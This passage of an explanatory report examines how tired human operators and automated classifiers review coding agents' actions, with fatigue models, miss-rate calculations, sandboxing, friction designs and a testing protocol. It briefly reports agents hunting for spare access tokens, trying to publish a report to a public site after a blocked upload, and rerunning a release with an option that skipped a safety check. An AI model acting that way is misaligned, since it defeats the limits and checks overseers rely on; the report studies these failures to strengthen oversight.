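Dangerous actions can get past the automated screen if too few actions are sent to the reviewer, and past the reviewer if too many are sent. Turan states that this result is "a direct consequence" of assuming a reviewer who only gets worse, not a finding about real people. Nobody fitted the curve to data. Turan also acknowledges that the idea of modelling a tiring reviewer comes from earlier work, and that it is optimistic to assume the reviewer starts out perfect.

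The curve produces this result only if the automated screen is also better than chance. Suppose a company sent a random selection of actions for review. Each extra action would be equally likely to be dangerous, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, so every extra review would add to the expected number of catches. The safest review rate would be 100%, however quickly the reviewer tired. Sending fewer actions helps only if the ones left out are much less likely to be dangerous than the ones sent.

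For the same reason, a developer shouldn't copy the 64–72% range. Two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, compared with one in a hundred in the engineer's day. When most actions are harmless, a good screen can leave out far more of them. The model also doesn't include recovery, so it predicts the same state for a reviewer who handles 65 actions in an hour as for one who spreads them over a week with rest in between.

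A company also has to decide which actions are dangerous before it can count how many its operators miss. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "cautious" one called 45 of the actions safe, while the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

### Sending 20 actions for review or all 300

The engineer's agent proposes 300 actions a day, 3 of them dangerous. Suppose the engineer has a capacity of 25 reviews a day, and the company adds an automated screen that sends only 20 actions for review, including 2 of the dangerous ones. Because 20 is within the engineer's capacity, the engineer catches both on Turan's curve. The only dangerous action missed that day is the one the screen let through.

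If the engineer reviews all 300 instead, the expected number of misses depends on when the dangerous actions appear. Assume they are equally likely to appear at any point in the day. The engineer would catch every dangerous action among the first 25, an average of 59% over the next 40, and 20% over the remaining 235. The average catch rate is:

(25 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 235 × 0.2) ÷ 300 = 0.319

The engineer therefore catches 0.96 of the 3 dangerous actions on an average day and misses about 2.04. Reviewing everything doubles the number of misses.

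The result is much less encouraging with measured catch rates. As a simplification, this estimate assumes that the engineer catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's study. With 20 prompts, the engineer catches 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 of the two dangerous actions shown and misses 1.66. Adding the one that the screen let through brings the total missed to 2.66. With all 300 prompts, the average catch rate is (50 × 0.17 + 250 × 0.05) ÷ 300 = 7%, so the engineer catches 0.21 of the three dangerous actions and misses 2.79.

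| Expected misses per day | 20 sent, 2 dangerous | 20 sent, 1 dangerous | All 300 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve, capacity 25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Measured catch rates | 2.66 | 2.83 | 2.79 |

When the reviewer is this weak, changing only the escalation rate barely reduces misses. Cutting the prompts by 93% prevents only about one miss every eight working days. The cut is worth making because it saves the engineer a lot of time, but the company shouldn't present it as a large gain in safety.

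The middle column shows what happens if the screen sends the operator only one of the three dangerous actions. The short queue then has almost no advantage on Turan's curve and is slightly worse at the measured rates. Before cutting prompts on safety grounds, a company therefore needs to know what share of dangerous actions its screen finds. At the measured rates, the screen has to find at least 41% of them to match a review of every action.

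The calculation may be too pessimistic about short queues, because it keeps the catch rate at 17% even though one action in ten is now dangerous. Operators who see dangerous actions that often may check more carefully. Yan's participants, who saw only 18 actions and had no other work, blocked about 60% of the agent's overreach. If the engineer did as well with the queue of 20, the expected number of misses would fall to about 0.8. Anthropic's study didn't test this, because each session included only one planted dangerous command.

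Even then, the reviewer would cause almost half of the remaining misses. If the company blocked all 20 flagged actions outright, it would miss only the one dangerous action that the screen failed to flag, but it would also stop 18 harmless actions.

### Why a second tired reviewer adds less than expected

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy for a weak one. If each misses 40% of dangerous actions, together they will miss 16% (40% × 40%), but only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

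In an invented example, each of two reviewers misses 10% of dangerous actions when fresh and 70% when tired, and is tired half the time, so each misses 40% on average. If they work the same shift and tire together, they both miss 1% of dangerous actions while fresh (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% while tired (0.7 × 0.7). That averages 25%, well above the 16% you would get by multiplying their average miss rates (0.4 × 0.4). If the company arranged the shifts so that one reviewer was always fresh while the other was tired, both would miss only 7% (0.1 × 0.7).

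Reviewers can fail together for reasons other than shared tiredness. They may read the same misleading explanation or lack the same piece of knowledge. Each may also approve quickly because they believe the other has checked properly. SPAR-H, a method written for the US nuclear regulator, requires analysts to rate the dependence between errors as zero, low, moderate, high or complete. According to Bell and Holroyd, the rating depends on the crew, the time, the location and the cues available. Two engineers on one team who answer the same prompt minutes apart, from identical screens, would probably have a dependence rating near the top of the scale.

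HEART has no such step, and its multipliers conflict on whether adding a reviewer helps. Little or no independent checking can triple the error rate, which suggests that a second reviewer is valuable. But each team member beyond those the task needs can raise it by a factor of 1.2. The most recent evidence for that figure is a study of driving tests, in which candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail with another candidate in the car, so we can infer little from it about reviewing commands.

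Dependence can also make a second failure less likely. In the simulator studies, some crews missed the deadline for starting an emergency cooling procedure but started it soon afterwards, when they had more time and clearer signs of trouble. The analysts, however, generally assumed that missing the deadline made a second failure at least as likely as before. A second review may likewise work better if the reviewer gets new information, such as a list of the files that a command will delete, instead of the same prompt again.

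At the catch rates Anthropic measured late in its sessions, adding a second reviewer would help little, even if the two worked with perfect independence. Two reviewers who each catch 5% of dangerous commands can together catch at most 10%, if they never catch the same one. If two such engineers each reviewed all 300 of the agent's actions, the expected misses would fall from 2.79 a day to 2.58 at best, and the review would take twice the labour.

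## Choosing controls that do not depend on an alert operator

ISO 14971 ranks safe design above protective measures, and both above warnings, instructions and training. On a drug pump, for example, a connector that fits only the right tube is safe design, a valve that closes when the drug flows too fast is a protective measure, and a label telling the nurse to check the flow is an instruction. Unlike the connector, the label works only if the nurse reads it and acts on it, which a tired nurse may not do.

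An approval prompt falls between the last two levels. Making the agent wait is a protective measure, but what happens next depends on a person reading text, as with a label. A developer who follows the order therefore considers what the agent can do, whether people can undo its actions, and what software can check before deciding what to ask the operator.

### Limiting what the agent can do

In the engineer's risk analysis, the agent already has an account that cannot delete live data. A sandbox limits the agent more broadly by running it in an environment cut off from other files, systems and networks.

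The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Some companies block only the worst actions. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, have configured their settings to block commands that delete a folder and everything in it.

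Limits on an agent fail when it has another way to do what they block. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching files and settings for other access tokens. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A company that removes a permission therefore also has to remove spare credentials and unneeded outside connections.

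People find other routes too. If the agent's account can't do ordinary work, an engineer may simply lend it their own.

### Making actions reversible

A careless approval does less harm if people can undo the action. Anthropic's automated check lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review because version control stores earlier versions of the code, so people can inspect and reverse the edits. Similarly, a database can mark records as deleted and erase them only after a month.

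Making actions reversible takes storage and engineering work, and a delay that protects against a mistaken deletion also slows an urgent one. Some actions cannot be undone, such as leaking a password or emailing a customer.

Actions can also be harder to reverse than people assume. Version control protects only committed work, so a command that resets a project can destroy a day of uncommitted changes. Anthropic now gives its automated check the project's current status before such a command runs. Someone also has to notice the damage while the old version still exists. If an overloaded engineer may not look at a table for two weeks, a backup kept for only seven days is not enough.

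### How Anthropic's automated review works

Anthropic's automated review, called auto mode, sorts an agent's actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead immediately, as do those that match a user's narrow "always allow" rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The second group, edits inside the project, also goes ahead. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is a language model.

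The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. The second reasons through the same material more carefully, but only if the first flags an action. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to the 0.4% mentioned earlier but raised misses to 17%.

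The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Leaving out the explanations means the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate program scans that material to protect the agent. Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that received only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

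When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if the agent is running without a user.

This rule counts blocked actions, so a harmful action that the classifier misses does not bring the user back. The rule also returns control when something has gone wrong and the user, like Bainbridge's plant operator, has not been following events. A developer could help by showing the user which actions the classifier blocked, and why, before they take over.

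### What the automated review misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its shared history. The automated check therefore still depends partly on the operator, because it infers consent from instructions that a tired person may have written carelessly.

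Anthropic's test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

In a separate test of deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so these rates may not apply to everyday work.

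If the earlier test's rates held for the engineer whose agent proposes 300 actions a day, 3 of them dangerous, the two-stage classifier would block about 2.5 dangerous actions and one harmless action a day. It would miss about one dangerous action every two days. At the catch rates measured in Anthropic's tester study, the engineer would miss almost three a day.

The company might want the engineer to review the actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. The engineer would then get about 24 harmless prompts a day and one dangerous one every three days. If the engineer caught 17% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did early in their sessions, this review would stop one dangerous action about every 19 working days, and the engineer would answer more than 450 prompts in that time. Reviewing only actions that nobody can undo would be a better use of the engineer's time.

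### Whether to replace human approval

The best argument for automated review is that it caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It also saves people the time they spend clicking.

One argument against it is that misses remain, which matters most for the minority of users who really do read every prompt.

People also learn less about what the agent has done. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposed code changes in the morning. An engineer can see from the changes what the agent produced, but not necessarily which credentials it used or what else it altered overnight. Less is lost than it seems, because someone who approves prompts without reading them doesn't learn much either. The engineer could learn more from a short morning report of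 blocked actions, new permissions and changes outside the project than from a night of prompts.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over many tasks and redesign it. Automated review moves human effort from real-time to systemic oversight only if the company gives somebody time for the systemic work. Otherwise, people may remain responsible for harm without any real power to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

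A further objection is that one model now checks another, and both may miss the same problems. The reviewing model may also rely too readily on its sources, much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether models that audit code for security flaws rely too much on another program's assurances. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of undue reliance, but it can't supply knowledge that both models lack.

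On balance, automated review is the better choice for large numbers of routine actions, and people should keep the few decisions that are hard to reverse. Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work roughly this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each step when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their examples do not show how common the practice is.

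In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Many users of these apps know less about computers than developers do. They are probably worse at judging a command, which is a reason to rely on the classifier instead, but they are also less likely to notice afterwards that something went wrong.

### Sending fewer prompts that are easier to check

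For the decisions that remain, checking the prompt should take less effort than working out the answer from scratch. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when they met this condition. A paragraph about why a deletion is safe does not meet it, because the engineer would have to investigate the database to verify the explanation. "Deletes 48,210 customer records from the live database" is easier to compare with what the engineer intended, provided a separate program produced the count.

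Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Operators may likewise approve requests they should deny if approving takes a single keystroke but denying requires a written reason.

Another option is to group related actions and show the operator their combined effect once the agent has finished a unit of work. This suits changes that the operator can still reverse. But an operator can miss a bad item in a long list with an "approve all" button.

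Even attentive people dislike checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops examined how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach found more errors.

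Sending fewer prompts helps only if the filter keeps the dangerous ones and, as Yan's experiment suggests, if people can recognise them.

### Asking for approval of plans

A plan lets the operator object before the agent has done any work, and it shows how the steps fit together. Approving one plan can also replace dozens of permission prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject commands, though many of those rejections are probably for reasons other than safety.

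People can also accept a bad plan because it reads well. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about a plan would help people avoid this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted one error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans. One group identified the assumptions behind each step, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

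The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and the "what if" group accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. After adjustment for individual differences and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a plan correctly than the group with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is a poor basis for adding such questions to a product. People's opinions are also a poor guide, since they rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

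The drafts in this experiment always followed the plans, but a real agent may depart from its plan after an unexpected error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An approved plan should therefore not authorise everything that follows. An automated check can compare each action with the plan and ask the operator for approval again before the agent acts on a system not in the plan. The operator still needs to spend a few minutes reading the plan carefully at the start, when they are likely to know most about the task.

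### Making people think before they approve

Friction means making approval slower or harder so that people think first. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on using them with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

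The researchers tested three kinds of friction. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click to see it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI help.

| When the AI system was wrong | Followed its suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
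|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| With friction | 48% | 27% |
| No AI help | – | 49% |

Friction helped, but people still did much worse than those with no AI system to mislead them. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly in their effects, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit first.

Friction made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions, including those where the AI system was right (57% correct, compared with 56%). The system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that friction lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the system was right. For approval prompts, where nearly every command is harmless, that loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit.

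Participants also tended to handle wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On average, friction helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. It may therefore help operators less at the end of a long day, although tiredness differs from a lasting personality trait. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still stop to think at the two-hundredth prompt.

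Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Friction is therefore worth using only for rare and serious actions, and it works best if software can check the answer. For instance, an engineer might have to type the name of the database they mean to change before the prompt shows the agent's target. If the names differ, the program refuses the command, even if the engineer would have overlooked the mismatch. But if engineers have to do this 50 times a day, they will paste the name without thinking or write a script that fills it in.

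### A near-total block on a drug combination

The most extreme form of friction is a hard stop, which doesn't let the user continue without outside help. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a hard stop at two hospitals in Philadelphia. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists already telephoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors prescribed the combination anyway.

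The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners either to this standard practice or to a computer alert that blocked the second order. Clinicians could get past the alert only by calling the pharmacy, if they urgently needed the antibiotic, or by entering that it was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes in 57% of the 194 cases in the alert group, versus 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

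But the block also delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no resulting infection or clot in the patients' records, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The same board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group. Afterwards, according to Penn Medicine, the hospitals relied on a call from a pharmacist.

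The trial doesn't show whether the block did more harm than good, because the researchers had not established how many bleeds it prevented. It also doesn't show that alerts usually backfire. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, though studies with good results may be more likely to be published.

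An AI developer can learn from the trial that a block needs an exception route that works within minutes at any hour. The developer should also measure what the block delays, because a log of prevented actions alone will make the block look like a complete success.

The exception route can also invite workarounds. Clinicians used the pneumonia option only seven times, so there is little sign that they abused it during the trial. But an option that opens the gate without involving another person is an obvious temptation, and busy nurses taped copies of wristbands to doorframes to avoid a much smaller inconvenience. Software agents can use workarounds too. In another of Anthropic's examples, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

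### Measures that only an employer can take

Mitchell and colleagues list six categories of oversight measures. They assign the first two mainly to developers and the last three to the organisations that use the agent. Developers and these organisations share responsibility for monitoring.

| Category | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a decision before seeing the agent's; explicit verification before a serious step | Developer |
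| Decision design | Limits on what the agent does without approval; reviewing related changes together | Developer |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times; planted tests | Both |
| Training and exercises | Practising the work without AI; learning to notice one's own failing attention | Employer |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Employer |
| Role design | Choosing qualified overseers; rewarding careful review | Employer |

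The inventory helps find options, but it doesn't rank them or estimate how well each works. It also focuses mostly on supporting the operator's judgement. Requiring approval for an agent's action still leaves the operator as the last barrier, unlike removing the agent's permission to take that action.

Breaks and shifts do not rely on tired people to recognise that they are tired, but their benefit for AI oversight is unproven. Anthropic's tester study did not examine breaks, and the Swedish triage nurses' decisions barely changed around them. Rotation and shifts also create handovers, and the next person may not know what the agent has been doing. The main drawback is the need for extra staff. Without them, each person has more to do, as in the ROSTERS trial.

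A developer can build a session timer, but only the employer can hire a second engineer, postpone a deadline, excuse someone from on-call duty or drop output targets that reward fast approval. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer not benefit from approving the agent's work. An engineer who supervises their own coding agent always benefits, because approval gets the job finished. The employer therefore has to pay for another reviewer for the riskiest actions.

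Training comes last because it depends on people remembering it when they are busy. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which measures at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching people about their biases. Practising without AI is easier to justify, since no interface can help an engineer who no longer understands database commands. But it takes working hours, and a company under pressure will probably cut it first.

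Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to this programme, including the claims that people will adapt to agents and that better tools and explanations will be enough. They agree that tools are necessary, but reply that explanations can mislead and that no interface fixes an exhausting schedule. This is convincing, although it applies less to tools that remove decisions altogether.

The other objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that current rules require oversight, and that training on the approvals of tired people could reward agents for being easy to approve. These are good replies to the claim that people can stop overseeing AI altogether, but they are weaker against the narrower proposal to automate routine approvals, which requires only that the automated check do better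 than the people it replaces. Mitchell and colleagues also include automated checks among their measures, for properties that need no human judgement.

### Controls for three of the engineer's tasks

Three rows from the engineer's risk analysis show how far the order of preference can reduce the dependence on attention.

| Possible error | Safe design | Protective measure | What the engineer still decides |
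|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a deletion on the live database | The agent can only mark records as deleted; the company keeps them for 30 days | An automated check blocks attempts to use other credentials | Whether a permanent deletion is urgent |
| Approves a script that sends out passwords | Scripts run in a sandbox with dummy passwords | The sandbox connects only to approved download sites | Whether to allow a new site |
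| Approves access rules that expose customer files | The storage settings forbid public access | A program blocks changes that don't match the group the engineer named | Who should have access |

The hard part with the database is handling exceptions. A colleague on duty can grant permission to erase one table, and the permission should expire after an hour so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The company should track how long these requests take, because if engineers wait half an hour for an answer, some will use their own accounts instead.

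The sandbox needs more maintenance because some legitimate scripts will fail until someone approves another site. An approved site can also host a harmful program, which could ruin the sandbox but would have no real passwords to send.

Changes to access rules depend most on the engineer's judgment, because a company can't forbid them all and software can't determine who ought to see a file. The engineer therefore names the intended group before seeing the agent's proposal, and the program compares the two. This fails if the engineer and the agent have misunderstood the request in the same way, so changes that affect customer files also need a second person who has read the original request. Few of these changes are urgent, so the employer can require any proposed in the engineer's tenth hour of work to wait until morning.

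## Testing with operators who are tired and busy

The controls for the engineer's three tasks still leave some decisions to a person, such as who should have access to customer files. To find out whether people decide well at the end of a long day, a company has to watch them work.

### Formative and summative tests

Designers run a formative test to find problems while they can still change the design. They may use a rough prototype and recruit five to eight people from each user group, the usual number according to slides from the National Academies. Participants can think aloud as they work. Company employees can take part, though the FDA warns that they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it.

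A summative test checks whether the finished design is safe enough to release. The FDA calls this human factors validation. Its 2016 guidance says participants should represent the real users and perform every critical task with the final interface under realistic conditions. It recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. The company's own employees normally can't take part, participants don't think aloud, and the company defines success for each task beforehand.

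Afterwards, the researchers interview participants about every use error and close call, looking for a cause in the design. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. The FDA lists reducing false alarms as the first remedy, ahead of changes to the manual and training. A company that relies on new instructions or training has to provide further data showing that they work. It also can't leave a harmful, fixable flaw for the next version.

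### What a one-hour session leaves out

In an ordinary usability session, a rested person works on one task in a quiet room for an hour. If prompts came every two minutes, as they do for the engineer in the risk analysis, that person would see only 30. In Anthropic's tester study, people caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so the session would end before that point.

The FDA's examples of conditions to recreate in testing include distractions, multitasking and several alarms at once, but not tiredness. Its general rule still covers tiredness if people use the product while tired. The guidance also warns that participants may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". It recommends waiting between training and testing, from an hour to a day or more, because people forget what they learned.

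A short session also distorts how often dangerous prompts appear. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous at work, a session of 30 will usually include none, so researchers may make five of the 30 dangerous to get enough data. Dangerous prompts are then about 17 times as common as they are at work.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers search for a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group and others in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer.

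*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this happens to professionals at work. The study added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a three-hour session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

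The settings differed in how rare cancers were, but the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. No patient depended on them there, so we would expect them to take less care than in the clinic. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be from 18% to 45%.

Airport screeners showed a similar pattern in another of Wolfe's studies, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

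Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently decline. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger drops in willingness, which suggests that publication bias exaggerates the average drop, but it is well established that willingness falls.

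The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, probably because this showed them how rare targets were. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts looking for abnormal blood cells shifted less than novices, and neither group shifted much without feedback. But nobody had told the participants how rare the abnormal cells were, whereas an engineer who has approved hundreds of commands without trouble already knows that dangerous ones are rare.

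Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 online volunteers each complete 1,420 letter searches and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The finding relies on people's own reports, but if it is right, a short test will make a design look better than it is, even when dangerous items are as rare as at work, because people have less time to get bored.

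A particular kind of danger can be much rarer than danger in general. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game for *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If the engineer's agent proposes one harmful access rule a week, that is one prompt in 1,500, or 0.07%.

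These experiments used images, not commands, so the effect on approval prompts could be larger or smaller. Until someone measures it, a test should keep dangerous prompts about as rare as they are at work.

### A protocol for the approval task

The following test would suit the engineer's job. The numbers are a starting point, and a formative run with five to eight engineers would show which to change.

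1. Recruit engineers who already supervise coding agents. Train them as customers would be trained, at least a day before the test.
2. Have each engineer attend two sessions on different days, one at the start of a shift and one after a real shift of at least eight hours. Choose the order at random.
3. Show 200 prompts in 100 minutes. That is four times the engineer's average rate, as in a busy spell with several agents.
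4. Plant one dangerous command among the first 20 prompts and another after the 150th. Whatever the engineer clicks, the dangerous command never runs.
5. Give the engineer a bug to fix in other code by the end of the session, with a bonus for finishing. Interrupt several times with pages about a fault, during both harmless and planted prompts.
6. Record every decision, including refusals of harmless commands and attempts to take back an approval.
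7. After the second session, interview the engineer about each miss.

Comparing the morning and evening sessions helps separate tiredness from alert fatigue, which Anthropic's study could not do. If engineers miss more late items than early ones even in the morning, the run of prompts is the more likely cause, and the company should reduce the number of prompts. If they miss more at the start of the evening session than at the start of the morning one, tiredness is more likely, and the company should review its shifts.

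The researchers should vary the type of danger and rotate the dangerous commands between positions so that the hardest one doesn't always come last. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with known targets helped them find more of the targets in the ordinary displays, apparently because targets seemed more common. In a later experiment, the benefit was greatest for the type of target that appeared most often in the added displays. An engineer who sees only planted deletions may learn to look for deletions and overlook a leaked password.

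Catching the early item may also make an engineer more alert for the late one, as happened with the airport screeners. To measure this, the researchers can replace the early item with a harmless prompt for a randomly chosen half of the engineers. When an engineer refuses a planted command, the agent should move on without revealing that it was a test.

For the same reason, the interview has to wait until both sessions are over, so a screen recording helps people remember. The FDA recommends neutral questions such as "What happened?" and "How did that happen?" The answers help the company distinguish engineers who didn't read the command from those who believed the agent's explanation, since the two groups need different remedies. Interviews with people who made no error are useful too. In another of the FDA's examples, three participants started to flush an infusion line while it was still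 attached to the patient, and two others avoided the error but found the same screen confusing.

Some engineers will say that they approved the command because they knew nothing in the test was real. The FDA calls an error caused by unrealistic conditions a "test artifact" and allows a company to set it aside. But if many participants give this explanation, the company may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

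### Consent and the effect of being watched

As with Anthropic's testers, being watched may make engineers more careful, while the lack of real consequences may make them less so. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce how much rarity hurt it. A company can measure how much its test sessions differ from normal work by planting a few items in real work and comparing the results.

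Evans and colleagues show how to plant cases with operators' consent. The hospital's ethics board approved the study and all 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part, but they did not know which cases were planted. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of official records. They revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. Each radiologist saw about eight planted cases, and none reported recognising one as part of the study.

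An AI company can ask engineers to agree to a study of how they work with agents, tell them it will withhold some details, and explain everything afterwards. Someone should be ready to call off the security team's response if an engineer reports a command planted for the study. The company should pause the study during real emergencies.

Test sessions can follow shifts that engineers would work anyway, so the study doesn't have to make anyone tired. It can offer participants a paid ride home and let them stop at any time. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so somebody outside their management should recruit them and keep individual results confidential. If a miss could damage their careers, engineers might also refuse every doubtful command during the study, and the results would be a poor guide to normal work.

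### How many operators a test needs

Suppose 15 engineers each face one planted command and all of them catch it. The true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate 15 engineers would all succeed about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). In general, if *n* people make no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The FDA chose its minimum of 15 test participants to uncover usability problems, not to show that the error rate is low. It describes validation as mainly qualitative and sets no numerical pass mark.

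The table lists how many engineers a company must test, with one planted command each, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than a given limit.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Requiring no misses keeps the test small but rejects many good designs. If engineers really miss only 1% of dangerous commands, a group of 59 has a 55% chance of catching every one. A test with 181 engineers that allows up to four misses also supports the 5% limit, and the same design would pass it 96% of the time. The company has to choose the number of engineers and allowed misses in advance, or it could keep adding people until the result looks good.

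A small test can be enough to reject a bad design. If 12 of 15 engineers miss the late command, the true miss rate is very probably above 56%.

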